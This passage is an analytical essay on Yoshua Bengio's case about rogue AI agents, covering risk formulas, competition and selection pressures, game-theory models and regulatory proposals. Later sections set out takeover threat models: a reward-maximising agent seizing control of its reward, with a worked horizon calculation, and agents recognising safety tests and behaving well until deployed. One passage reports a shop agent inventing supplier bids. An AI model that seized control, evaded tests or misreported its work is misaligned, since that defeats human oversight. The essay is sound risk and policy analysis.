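If nobody ever gave such a system a catastrophic goal on purpose, P(B) would be zero, and the risk would fall only to 10%. If P(C) were zero instead, the risk would fall to 4%. So on these numbers, someone who thinks ChaosGPT's admirers are too few or too unserious to matter should still be nearly as worried as before.

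The middle factor assumes that B and C are independent once A is true. They probably aren't, since wide access to the technology would make both more likely. But with probabilities of 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, the chance of at least one must lie between 0.5, if B happens only when C does, and 0.7, if the two never happen together. The risk therefore stays between 10% and 14%, however B and C are related.

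D also depends on who builds the agent and how many attempts there are, which a single number doesn't show. A defence that works against a careless company may not work against a determined killer. And if many people build rogue agents over the years, the defences have to hold every time. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has only about a 60% chance of stopping 50 in a row, so a D of 0.6 may already assume a very good defence.

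Bengio also recommends calculating the risk from each expert's answers and then averaging the risks, instead of averaging the answers first. The difference can be large. For example, one expert might put both P(A) and the chance that defences fail at 0.9, and another might put both at 0.1, with each sure that someone will build a rogue agent if it is possible. Averaging their answers first gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Calculating each expert's risk first gives 81% and 1%, which average to 41%.

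### Would cutting access cut the risk?

Next to the formula Bengio remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 "would reduce the overall probability by almost as much". He does not show the calculation, but a simple model can test it. Let N people be able to build a superhuman agent, and let each have the same independent probability p of producing a rogue one, whether from malice or carelessness. The probability that at least one of them does so is

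1 − (1 − p)^N

This takes the place of the formula's middle factor. The table applies a thousandfold cut in access to four invented cases.

| Each builder's probability p | Builders before and after the cut | Chance of a rogue agent before | Chance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 → 1 | 9.5% | 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 0.01 | 1,000 → 1 | 99.996% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 → 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | about 10-fold |
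| 0.01 | 1,000,000 → 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.996% | almost none |

Bengio is right in the first case, when N × p is well below 1. The chance of a rogue agent is then almost exactly N × p, so dividing the number of builders by 1,000 divides the chance by nearly as much. When N × p is well above 1, a rogue agent is practically certain, and removing most of the builders may barely change that. With p at 0.01, halving the number of builders from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance only from 99.996% to 99.3%.

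This is a problem for Bengio, because his argument about genocidal humans is strongest when so many people have access that somebody is bound to try. The more certain that is, the less accurate his remark becomes. Restriction could still help, since a hundredfold reduction would be enormous. But it seems that strict limits could achieve a great deal where mild ones would achieve almost nothing, and Bengio's 2023 essay did propose banning powerful autonomous systems outright.

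The model also gives every builder the same p, but any real rule would stop some kinds of builders more than others. Bengio wants the remaining builders to be people with high ethical standards who follow rigorous procedures, with a committee deciding what to ask the system in its first tests. If that worked, p would fall along with N, and the risk could fall more than a thousandfold. If the rules stopped 999 law-abiding companies but missed the one hostile group, almost all of the risk would remain.

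### The objection from defending AI systems

The sceptic objects that if a midsize company can afford a superhuman system, then governments, banks and hospitals can too, so a rogue agent would have to defeat their systems as well as the people who run them. This objection concerns statement D in the FAQ, which, read literally, counts only *existing* defences and leaves out those that the same technology would make possible. The sceptic adds that defenders should be in the majority, since accidents and evil intentions are the exception, and that limiting access would weaken the defenders.

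Bengio accepts part of this. AI could help to detect pathogens, track fraud and protect computer networks, and he wants far more research on systems that could counter a rogue AI. The only systems he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe. But he doesn't think defensive AI would be enough protection. It would have to be safe and aligned itself, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, while an attacker doesn't have to solve that problem first. He also points out that today's cyber defences are designed for one carefully written piece of malicious code, and an AI could launch many different ones at once.

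Bengio is most concerned about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up with existing data and computers, and gets a system far ahead of all others. For a while, no defending system would be comparably intelligent, however many weaker ones people were running. If progress comes in jumps, this is a good reply to the objection that defenders' systems would stop an attacker's. But if it comes in small steps, most defenders will have systems nearly as good as the attacker's, and the objection largely holds, except where attack is inherently easier than defence. A pathogen might be an example, because a defender has to make and distribute a vaccine while the attacker only has to release the disease.

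The harm that restriction could do to defenders is easier to bound. In the 12% illustration, defences fail with probability 0.4. If limiting access ruined them completely, that probability would rise to 1, multiplying the risk by two and a half. Cutting 1,000 builders to one, by contrast, lowers the middle factor at least a hundredfold in the first two rows of the table. Restriction would increase the risk mainly if hostile builders ignored the limits and defenders obeyed them. Bengio answers that groups working in secret would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, and that an international organisation should build a safe superhuman system to protect everyone else in case one of those groups succeeds.

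## Competition as a reason to build agents: Bengio's case of 2023 and 2025

In the 12% illustration, most of the risk came from people who would never set a catastrophic goal on purpose. Bengio expects them to build dangerous agents anyway, mainly because of competition. In his May 2023 essay, he wrote that companies and armed forces may give their systems more autonomy simply to make them stronger, and that the danger comes with the autonomy.

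In one of Bengio's examples, an army tells an AI to destroy the enemy's computer infrastructure. The AI works out that it would do this better with more experience and data, and it comes to treat the people on the enemy's side as obstacles, although the army never ordered an attack on them. Bengio thinks something like this could happen even if the instructions said to avoid large-scale harm, because the AI may interpret the instructions differently from the people who wrote them.

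Knowing how to build safe AI would not remove the motive to build unsafe systems. Bengio conceded in *AI Scientists*, a post published shortly before the essay, that unsafe systems might still bring a military or market advantage. In his FAQ, he adds that companies profit by deploying their systems widely, and that people who depend on a system may resist unplugging it even when it is dangerous.

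Gwern had already argued that firms would remove humans from the loop because humans are slow. Bengio's argument depends less on speed and also covers states, which are not subject to any regulator.

### Selection

Bengio also describes how autonomy could spread without anyone deciding that it should, even if each engineer only wanted a slightly better product. Thousands or millions of engineers and hackers make small changes to the code of AI systems or to their instructions. They share the versions that work best, which others then change further. Bengio expects the more autonomous versions to do better, because a system that can act can gather the information it needs, learn faster and increase its own power. It can also deceive people better, which may at first suit whoever set its goals.

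He took this argument from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which involves genes. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones. Something similar has happened with web browsers. After Google's Chrome won most of the market, Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and based its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

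A small advantage is enough if the process runs for long. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the AI systems in use acts without approval, and that in each round of copying people copy such designs 10% more often than designs that wait for approval. After n rounds, the ratio of autonomous systems to supervised ones is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

After 50 rounds, 54% of the systems are autonomous, and after 100 rounds, more than 99% are. But if people copied autonomous designs 10% less often, the same process would nearly eliminate them. The argument therefore depends on what makes people copy a design.

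Hendrycks answers with a story about advertising. A company starts by checking everything its AI produces, but after months without a correction it drops the checks to save time. After a year of good advertisements written from detailed instructions, the company realises that simply asking the AI for a new campaign based on past successes would be more efficient. For such an open-ended task, the AI may need access to a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Each step looks reasonable given the AI's record. Meanwhile, a less scrupulous competitor replaces the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has all the options of the law-abiding one and some others, so it will tend to win.

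He also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned by playing against itself. It was far stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the point to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, since this reduces human control over their inner workings. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up the power to intervene, because AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

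Hendrycks argues for a stronger claim than Bengio needs, that selection will produce *selfish* AIs, meaning ones that spread at the expense of humans whether or not they intend to. Premise 2 requires only that autonomy gives an advantage to whoever deploys it. A reader could doubt that AIs will evolve like lions and cuckoos, two of Hendrycks's comparisons, and still expect firms to copy a competitor that has stopped checking its advertisements. Hendrycks also concedes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

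### Profit, security and self-deception

Bengio and colleagues restate the argument in a section of their 2025 paper on what drives the development of superintelligent agents. They begin with profit. Private capital now supplies the vast majority of investment in AI research, and many leading laboratories are organised to make money. The paper cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value of about 10 quadrillion US dollars.

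Net present value is what a stream of future income is worth today, with later income counting for less. At a discount rate of 5%, for instance, $10 quadrillion is the value of an extra $500 trillion a year forever, about four times the world's current annual output. No company could collect the whole $10 quadrillion, but a thousandth of it would still be $10 trillion. Bengio and colleagues use the figure to show that investors have reason to spend far more than they have so far, and it supports that point even if it is ten times too high.

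The estimate is weak evidence about the value of autonomy, however, because it covers human-level AI in general, and some of that value would come from systems that only give advice. Premise 2 depends on the difference between what people can earn with autonomous agents and what they can earn with systems that leave the decisions to humans. Drexler thought that bounded services under human direction could provide nearly everything people want, so he could accept the $10 quadrillion figure without changing his mind.

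National security adds to the pressure to build agents, even where there is no prospect of profit. Governments increasingly expect AI to shift the balance of power and don't want to fall behind.

The paper calls people's tendency to believe what suits them *motivated reasoning*. The motive may be money, power, or the wish to see oneself as a good person. Someone who runs an AI company might sincerely conclude that the world is safer if their company builds autonomous agents first. Such a person can know every argument about the danger and still let the company build them.

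Bengio and colleagues compare the result to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage. The crisis is a good example of leaders knowingly taking a terrible risk, but both governments backed down within two weeks, once the danger was clear to each. Developers who make an agent slightly more autonomous every few months may never reach a point where the danger is that clear, so the crisis's peaceful end is less reassuring about AI agents.

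### A game with two companies

A simple game with illustrative numbers can show how two companies might end up building agents that both would rather do without. Two companies sell business software, and each must choose between building autonomous agents and building AI that asks for approval. If neither builds agents, each earns 10. If only one builds them, it takes customers from the other and earns 15, while the other earns 4. If both build them, neither gains customers, both pay for the agents' mistakes, and each earns 7.

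| | B holds back | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 15 |
| **A builds agents** | A earns 15, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Whatever B does, Company A earns more by building. If B holds back, A earns 15 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 7 by building and 4 by holding back. B is in the same position, so both build and earn 7 when they could each have earned 10 by holding back together. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each company would prefer mutual restraint but earns less if it holds back alone.

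In his 2023 essay, Bengio asks for "incentives and penalties" to counter the advantage that autonomous AI gives to companies. In the game, a company that expects a penalty f for building agents earns 15 − f if its rival holds back, which is less than the 10 it would earn from restraint when f is above 5. If its rival also builds, it earns 7 − f, which is less than the 4 it would earn from restraint when f is above 3. An expected penalty above 5 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 4 would keep only one company out, because a company would still earn more by building alone (11 instead of 10) but less by joining a rival that had already built (3 instead of 4).

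The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the violation. If that chance is one in four, the fine must exceed 20, because a quarter of 20 is 5. A company earns less than 20 in every cell of the table, so it may be unable to pay. If a court can take only what the company has earned, a lone builder expects to keep three-quarters of 15, or 11.25, and two builders expect to keep 5.25 each. A company that held back would earn less, 10 in the first case and 4 in the second, so both companies build however large the official fine is. To deter them, the regulator would have to detect more than three violations in seven. Bengio makes a related observation about pollution: corporations pollute and pay the fine when it is smaller than the profit.

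A national penalty also does not apply abroad. If A expects to pay 6 and B is in a country with no such rule, A holds back and B builds. A then earns 4 and B earns 15, and the dangerous agents exist anyway. This is the best reason for Bengio and colleagues' claim that global coordination is the only solution. It also gives A a reason to lobby against the penalty.

"Only" may be too strong, though, because companies meet each other year after year. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and both build agents permanently after the first breach. A company that breaks ranks gains 5 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. If each year's earnings count for d times as much as the previous year's, the later losses are worth

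3d ÷ (1 − d)

which exceeds 5 when d is above 0.625. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a d of about 0.91, so it would lose about 30 in order to gain 5. Restraint could then last without any regulator. But each company must be able to see promptly what the other is doing, and the first to build must not gain a permanent lead. Neither condition is safe to assume. Companies can develop agents in secret, and a lasting lead is just what many of them hope for.

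The 7 in the table is also open to question. If agents were useful enough to grow the whole market, two builders might earn 12 each, more than they would by holding back. Both would still build, and the expected penalty needed to stop them would rise above 8. But the companies would no longer face a dilemma. Both would prefer this outcome to holding back, and only outsiders would bear the danger, so the companies would have no reason of their own to want a treaty. This would strengthen Bengio's argument that agents will be built, while making it less likely that competitors will agree to stop.

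### When the builders share the danger

The table leaves out the possibility that the agents destroy both companies and everyone else. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this possibility can make it a completely different game.

She begins with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who has more weapons than the other takes all of the other's property, worth 10. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own, no matter who builds. These are one player's expected results under her rules:

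| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | I build alone | Both build | Only my rival builds | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With no danger, building is always better, as in the game with two companies. When destruction is certain, building is always worse, because the player loses everything anyway and has also paid to build. When the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by building only if the other does.

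With her payoffs, the best choice also depends on p, the probability of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is negative when p is above 45%. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and staying out is worth −10, so joining is better if p is below 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If destruction meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, a chance of just under 1% would be enough to make building alone a bad idea. But the 90% threshold would not change, because once the rival has built, the danger is there whatever the other player does, and staying out only means losing the property if both survive.

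The shared danger therefore makes an agreement much easier to keep, but holding back alone is still unsafe. In the two-company game, each side would cheat on an agreement unless cheating were punished. In Grace's game, for a wide range of probabilities, neither side would want to cheat as long as it trusted the other to hold back. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), also by Grace, gives another reason to avoid a race, which is that the AI itself may win it, whereas in an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win.

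Trust requires that both sides see the danger. Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody who knows what sand is wants to eat it. If advanced AI is as bad for its builders as she fears it may be, giving them good information might do much to deter them. The sceptic in the FAQ hoped for the same thing, and Bengio answered that greed, malice, false beliefs and recklessness would prevent it.

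His reply is stronger than it looks, because in Grace's game one mistaken player can lead both to build. Suppose the chance of destruction is 60%, and one player knows this while the other, through motivated reasoning, believes it is 20%. The optimist does better by building whatever the careful player does, expecting +5 rather than 0 if the careful player holds back, and −3 rather than −10 if the careful player builds. The careful player then expects −7 from building and −10 from holding back, and so builds too. Motivated reasoning by one company's leaders could therefore lead other companies to build even if their leaders judge the risk accurately. Grace herself notes that irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem.

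Grace also questions whether racing is the best response to a racing opponent. In one of her models, each side divides its effort between making AI capable and making it safe. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into capability, and a player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first. The player should still choose safety, because half of that safety work also makes the opponent's AI safer, and a safe victory for the opponent is better than an unsafe one for the player. She warns that the result is sensitive to the assumptions, most obviously that the opponent will use the safety research. A company that cares mainly about its own profit would also value an opponent's safe victory much less.

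### Technologies that people gave up

Grace also argues against inevitability from history, listing valuable technologies that people have delayed or largely avoided over concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

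Several of these cases fit Bengio's argument quite well, because rules stopped the work. Regulators banned the vaccine trials, and China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies. The DNA moratorium is better evidence against premise 4, since the scientists saw a danger and stopped voluntarily. But their profession was small, and none of them stood to lose a market to a competitor who continued.

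Human genetic engineering is a harder case for Bengio. Grace says that cloning and genetic manipulation might make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them and never explicitly agreed not to. In his post, Bengio cites human cloning as an area where the world has experience of international agreements. Whichever account is right, the example shows that states can forgo an advantage together. It may not apply to agents, because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the benefit, whereas a company could profit from an agent within months. Agents would also be much easier to hide than a generation of cloned or genetically engineered children.

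Grace's more general criticism applies to both Hendrycks and Bengio. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure above zero as unlimited, so they expect some pressure for agents to produce extremely agentic systems extremely soon. A large benefit doesn't guarantee a fast response. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. By 2023, though, companies were already putting billions of dollars into AI, so neglect wouldn't slow them down and they would have to stop on purpose, as some did for a time in 2026.

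### Do buyers want control?

Customers might punish a company that builds uncontrollable agents before any regulator does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argue that this requires no drastic policy. One commercial reason to agree with them is that buyers want control, since a firm that pays for an agent's mistakes will prefer a product that asks before it does anything expensive.

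If they are right about the market, the game with two companies has the wrong payoffs. Suppose distrustful customers take 6 from the earnings of any company that builds agents. Each company then earns less by building than by holding back, whether its rival holds back (9 instead of 10) or builds (1 instead of 4). Both companies therefore hold back, without a government having to fine them. Anthropic gave a small example of a deployer choosing control for its own reasons when it withheld a payment interface from its shop agent.

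But buyers can punish only the faults they notice, and they have little reason to punish faults that cost other people money. An owner who saw Claude Opus 5's record balance in the vending simulation, but not the supplier bids it invented, would have bought it again. Hendrycks predicts that designs will spread by *appearing* useful as well as by being useful, and buyers often can't tell the difference. An agent that its buyer fully controls can also endanger everyone else if the buyer tells it to do something harmful.

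The demand for control may also weaken as agents improve. In Hendrycks's story, the company wanted control at the start and gave it up because nothing had gone wrong. A firm might read every order its purchasing agent places in the first month and none in the twelfth. Both sides can therefore explain a market full of cautious products today. They disagree about whether buyers would still want approval steps once an agent was nearly always right. The answer may be different for a bakery ordering flour than for a hospital ordering drugs.

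In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider what governments should do if the risks turn out to be serious. They warn that extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release, have downsides, and they prefer making society more resilient to harm. For Bengio, resilience would leave the incentive to build dangerous agents in place, because it reduces the harm from each failure but does not make any developer hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, so their alternative also depends on political will that has been lacking.

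## 2023 and 2024: Bengio's proposals for bans, licences and limits

From May 2023, Bengio asked governments to restrict dangerous agents before anyone built them, rather than rely on resilience alone. Within a year he had put forward seven versions of this idea, two of them with co-authors in the journal *Science*. They range from an outright ban to a duty on developers to show that their plans are safe, and the rules for the same agent would differ greatly between them.

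A hypothetical coding agent illustrates the differences. A company asks it to rewrite some old billing software and lets it work unattended for a month. It can run programs, search the web and rent servers within a budget. Its developer started with a language model well beyond GPT-4 and used reinforcement learning to make it better at finishing long programming jobs. It programs better than most people but is poor at persuasion and strategy. It could not escape the company's control if it tried, but nobody has proved that it is safe.

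### Two bans in May 2023

In his post *AI Scientists*, Bengio argued that an AI system could be immensely useful by explaining what it observes, without acting at all. Society could then do without the riskier systems that do act, and he suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe". He did not say how powerful a system had to be for the ban to apply or who would judge the proof, but he thought the rules would have to be national and international.

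No powerful agent would have qualified for this exception in 2023. In the same post, Bengio wrote that the methods for training the most capable systems gave no quantitative safety guarantees, unlike the methods for building bridges or nuclear plants. Developers asked a system a finite number of questions and checked the answers, which told them little about situations they had not tested. Bengio suggested that a real guarantee might come from software that estimated the probability of major harm before each action and blocked the action if the estimate exceeded a tiny threshold set by people, but nobody could yet do this for a powerful agent.

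Bengio set a clearer threshold in his essay on rogue AIs later that month, writing that it would be "a good start" to ban systems beyond the abilities of GPT-4 that are given autonomy and agency. A company could still have sold a stronger model as a chatbot, but not as an autonomous agent. He mentioned no exception for agents proven safe. The ban would need national laws and a treaty. He thought rivals such as the United States, China and Russia might sign because a rogue AI would endanger all of them, just as fear of nuclear war had brought Washington and Moscow to negotiate.

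GPT-4 is a low threshold by the standards of 2026. The ban would probably have outlawed Luna's shop in San Francisco, and it is hard to argue that a shop agent endangers humanity. Bengio could answer that nobody knew in 2023 at what level the danger would begin, so a ban needed a wide margin. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because any competent programmer can give a model autonomy at home just by writing an agent wrapper. A government could prevent this only by controlling who gets the model, and Bengio's next proposals were largely about that.

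### Licences and limits on access

In the FAQ of June 2023, Bengio argues that some policies suit any dangerous technology, and lists monitoring, capability evaluations, licensing, reporting and audits. International rules on biological agents, for example, do not depend on knowing the exact pathogen. He is replying to a sceptic who doubts that anyone can write rules for a technology that does not exist yet, and who asks whether people could have worked out aircraft safety before the Wright brothers.

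He wanted stricter limits on superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe. Developers would not publish the code, the trained models or some of the engineering tricks behind these systems, which a neutral international organisation would ideally hold. He would leave most specialised systems alone. A system that knows only one field may make mistakes, but people are unlikely to lose control of it because it does not understand how the wider world works.

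Bengio turned these ideas into a list of measures for a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he names four conditions for an AI to cause major harm, and proposes that governments act on each:

- *Access*: who can use or modify the system, and under what duties. Very few people may fly a passenger jet, and airlines select them for skill and trustworthiness.
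- *Misalignment*: how far the system's goals depart from what people intend.
- *Raw intellectual power*: how well it understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- *Scope of actions*: what it can affect. A system that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

If a disaster requires all four conditions, partial measures against each can together make it much less likely. If a government could only halve the chance of each condition, and the four were independent, the chance of all of them occurring together would fall to one sixteenth of its original level. But they are not fully independent, because an intelligent enough system might find ways to widen its own access and scope. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the most intelligent systems, which worried Bengio most.

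To restrict access, he proposed licences for both companies and individuals working with highly capable systems. Only licence holders could have the source code and trained model of a system above a critical level of competence. Developers would also have to register any advanced model that took more than a specified amount of computing power to train. Governments would control how far highly capable systems could act through the internet or specialised tools. He wanted criminal law to back the prohibitions, along with a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trade barriers would put pressure on countries that did not comply.

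Bengio's most far-reaching proposal was for strict requirements or outright bans on highly advanced AI trained by methods known to risk goals emerging inside the system, "such as reinforcement learning", until there was clear evidence of safety. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT more helpful, so a ban could have covered ordinary chatbots as well as agents, depending on what counted as highly advanced.

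### Rules that tighten as systems improve

In October 2023, Bengio and 24 co-authors, including his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, took a more flexible approach. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, whose final version *Science* published in May 2024, proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then support the same law.

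The strictest proposed measures apply to exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that people might be unable to control. Governments would need to be ready to require a licence for developing these systems, limit their autonomy in key roles in society, and stop their development or use if they show worrying capabilities. These limits would last until adequate protections were ready. Governments would acquire the powers now, but would not necessarily use them.

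The restriction on autonomy in key roles is a response to competition, which, the paper warns, may force companies, governments and armed forces to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions. AI systems could then end up running critical parts of society without having schemed to do so. If every bank had to have a person check large loans, no bank would lose business to a rival that skipped the check. The paper does not list the key roles, but *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, from February 2023, discusses a similar restriction, which would bar systems above a certain level of agency from energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Most of these sectors already have regulators who could enforce such a rule, although armed forces largely supervise themselves.

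For today's most powerful systems, which take billion-dollar supercomputers to train, Bengio and colleagues would require a *safety case*. This is a structured argument that a system will stay within acceptable limits, with evidence and claims that an auditor could disprove. The coding agent's developer might claim that it cannot copy itself to outside servers. The evidence could be a list of the network connections open to it and a record of attempts to make it break out, and a single successful copy would refute the claim. Bengio and colleagues would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research undue bureaucracy. They add that a safety case should be acceptable even to people who expect AI to remain limited, since it is easier to show that a system with limited abilities is safe.

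Bengio went back to the Senate on 6 December with a stricter demand. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he argues that developers of potentially catastrophic systems must demonstrate safety before full training as well as before deployment. He compares these systems to new drugs, which count as unsafe until the manufacturer proves otherwise. Regulators would use the amount of computing power as a first indication of which systems to examine. They would also hold a secured, one-way off-switch, because a developer making money from a system might not want to turn it off.

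It is unclear how a developer could show that a system is safe before training it. Tests on smaller versions would provide some evidence, but Bengio and colleagues point out that unforeseen capabilities appear as developers scale systems up. A lenient regulator might accept these tests and a plan for stopping if something went wrong, while a strict one would refuse every application, which would amount to a ban.

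### Agents that nobody can safely test

The last of these proposals was for a ban on a smaller class of systems. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science* with Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They argued that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

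A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and choose between them by how well it expects each to serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long period. Its developers expect it to earn reward by doing what they want, but an agent that planned well enough could discover that it can also get reward by taking control of whatever delivers the reward and stopping anyone from interfering.

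A calculation with invented numbers shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 unit of reward a day. It earns 0.9 on average by doing its job, because its supervisors sometimes withhold reward. It could instead spend 30 days, unrewarded, trying to seize control of the reward. The attempt has a 95% chance of success, after which the agent earns 1 every day. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing. An agent that maximises its expected total over T days does better by seizing control when

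0.95 × (T − 30) > 0.9 × T

which is true when T is above 570. An agent that looks a year ahead keeps working, and one that looks two years ahead tries to take over. If its chance of success were below 90%, however, no horizon would be long enough. The danger therefore requires both a long horizon and great ability, and the ban covers only agents that have both.

In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen described what he expects an agent to do after a successful takeover. With its reward already set to the maximum, its only remaining incentive would be to prevent interruptions. It could never reduce the probability of an interruption to zero, but it could always lower it a little further by using more energy. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect. Agents without a reward signal have a similar incentive if they plan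 far enough ahead, because staying switched on helps them achieve their goals.

Cohen had set out the assumptions in an earlier paper. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and must seek information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with how the reward reaches it, and testing this must not have too many drawbacks. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen says the argument covers only agents that meet these conditions and does not show whether people are likely to build them.

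The assumption about interfering with reward is the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, even though pleasure helped to shape what they want. A trained agent might similarly come to care about working software and not about the reward used to train it. Cohen agrees that the assumption is less plausible for humans, and admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He replies that reinforcement learning exists to make agents choose whatever maximises reward, and that an agent that considers different explanations of where reward comes from will tend to do better in a complicated world. That is a good reason to expect the problem in a very strong reward-maximiser, but it doesn't show whether training produces one in practice.

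CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, describes a dilemma in testing whether an agent would escape human control. Testers seem to need to give the agent an opportunity to escape. The agent may take a real opportunity, but if the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until someone deploys it.

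Suppose testers think it equally likely that an agent is safe or dangerous. A safe agent always passes a fake test. A dangerous one passes only if it sees through the test, with probability s. After a pass, the probability that the agent is dangerous is

s ÷ (1 + s)

If s is 0.1, a pass lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If s is 0.9, the probability falls only to 47%, and if s is 1, it stays at 50%. More capable agents are presumably better at recognising tests, so the tests become less informative as the danger grows. Cohen imagines years of research and hundreds of papers showing that some trick works on the most advanced agents of the day, none of which would apply to the first agent that sees through it.

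Bengio accepts that some long-term planning agents might be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to build one that could thwart human control and would choose not to. He would relax the ban once someone worked out how.

### Controlling the resources

Nobody can safely test whether an agent could escape human control, so a law cannot simply forbid the agents that could. Cohen explained to the Center for AI Policy how indirect measures might replace such a test. Experts would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the training and resources needed to produce an agent with those capabilities. One rough measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers could build what they liked below a safe threshold, which Cohen placed loosely between 10²⁰ and somewhere above 10³⁰ operations. Above it, they could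 not run algorithms that would produce arbitrarily competent long-term plans.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, the *Science* paper, combines these production controls with mandatory reporting, according to a library abstract. Cohen suggests that the United States could either deny other countries the necessary hardware or sign treaties under which each side adopts similar limits and lets the other verify compliance.

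Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, however large they are. His interviewer objected that predicting human writing perfectly might take more than human intelligence. Cohen agreed, but said that such a system would use its extra intelligence to choose the words a human would have chosen, so its actions would be no more effective than a person's. He conceded that someone might retrain it to use that intelligence for another goal. This is a serious weakness in the exemption, because the part of the work that takes the most resources would be legal, and the retraining might need so few that it could be done unnoticed.

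Companies could also build agents that plan only for the short term. Cohen has proposed one that works in a sealed room with a human user and is designed to maximise only the reward it gets before the door opens. Its advice could affect the outside world only after that period ends. He acknowledges that the design would be inconvenient for many businesses because the agent could not respond to the economy minute by minute. Competition would therefore discourage its use unless the law favoured it.

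### The coding agent under each proposal

| Proposal | Verdict on the coding agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, *AI Scientists* (May 2023) | Banned, if it counts as powerful | It acts in the world and nobody has proved it safe |
| Bengio, essay on rogue AIs (May 2023) | Banned | Its model is beyond GPT-4 and it has autonomy |
| Bengio, FAQ (June 2023) | Untouched by the access limits, though it might need a licence | It is not superhuman on a vast array of tasks |
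| Bengio, Senate testimony (July 2023) | Licensed, with limits on its web access, and possibly banned | It is highly capable, and its developer used reinforcement learning |
| Bengio and colleagues, *Science* (posted October 2023) | No licence, but a safety case if its model is among the most powerful | It could not circumvent human control |
| Bengio, Senate statement (December 2023) | Licensed before full training, if the regulator judged it potentially catastrophic | The amount of computing power would trigger the examination |
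| Cohen and colleagues, *Science* (April 2024) | Not banned, though its developer might have to report it | It is not capable enough to escape |

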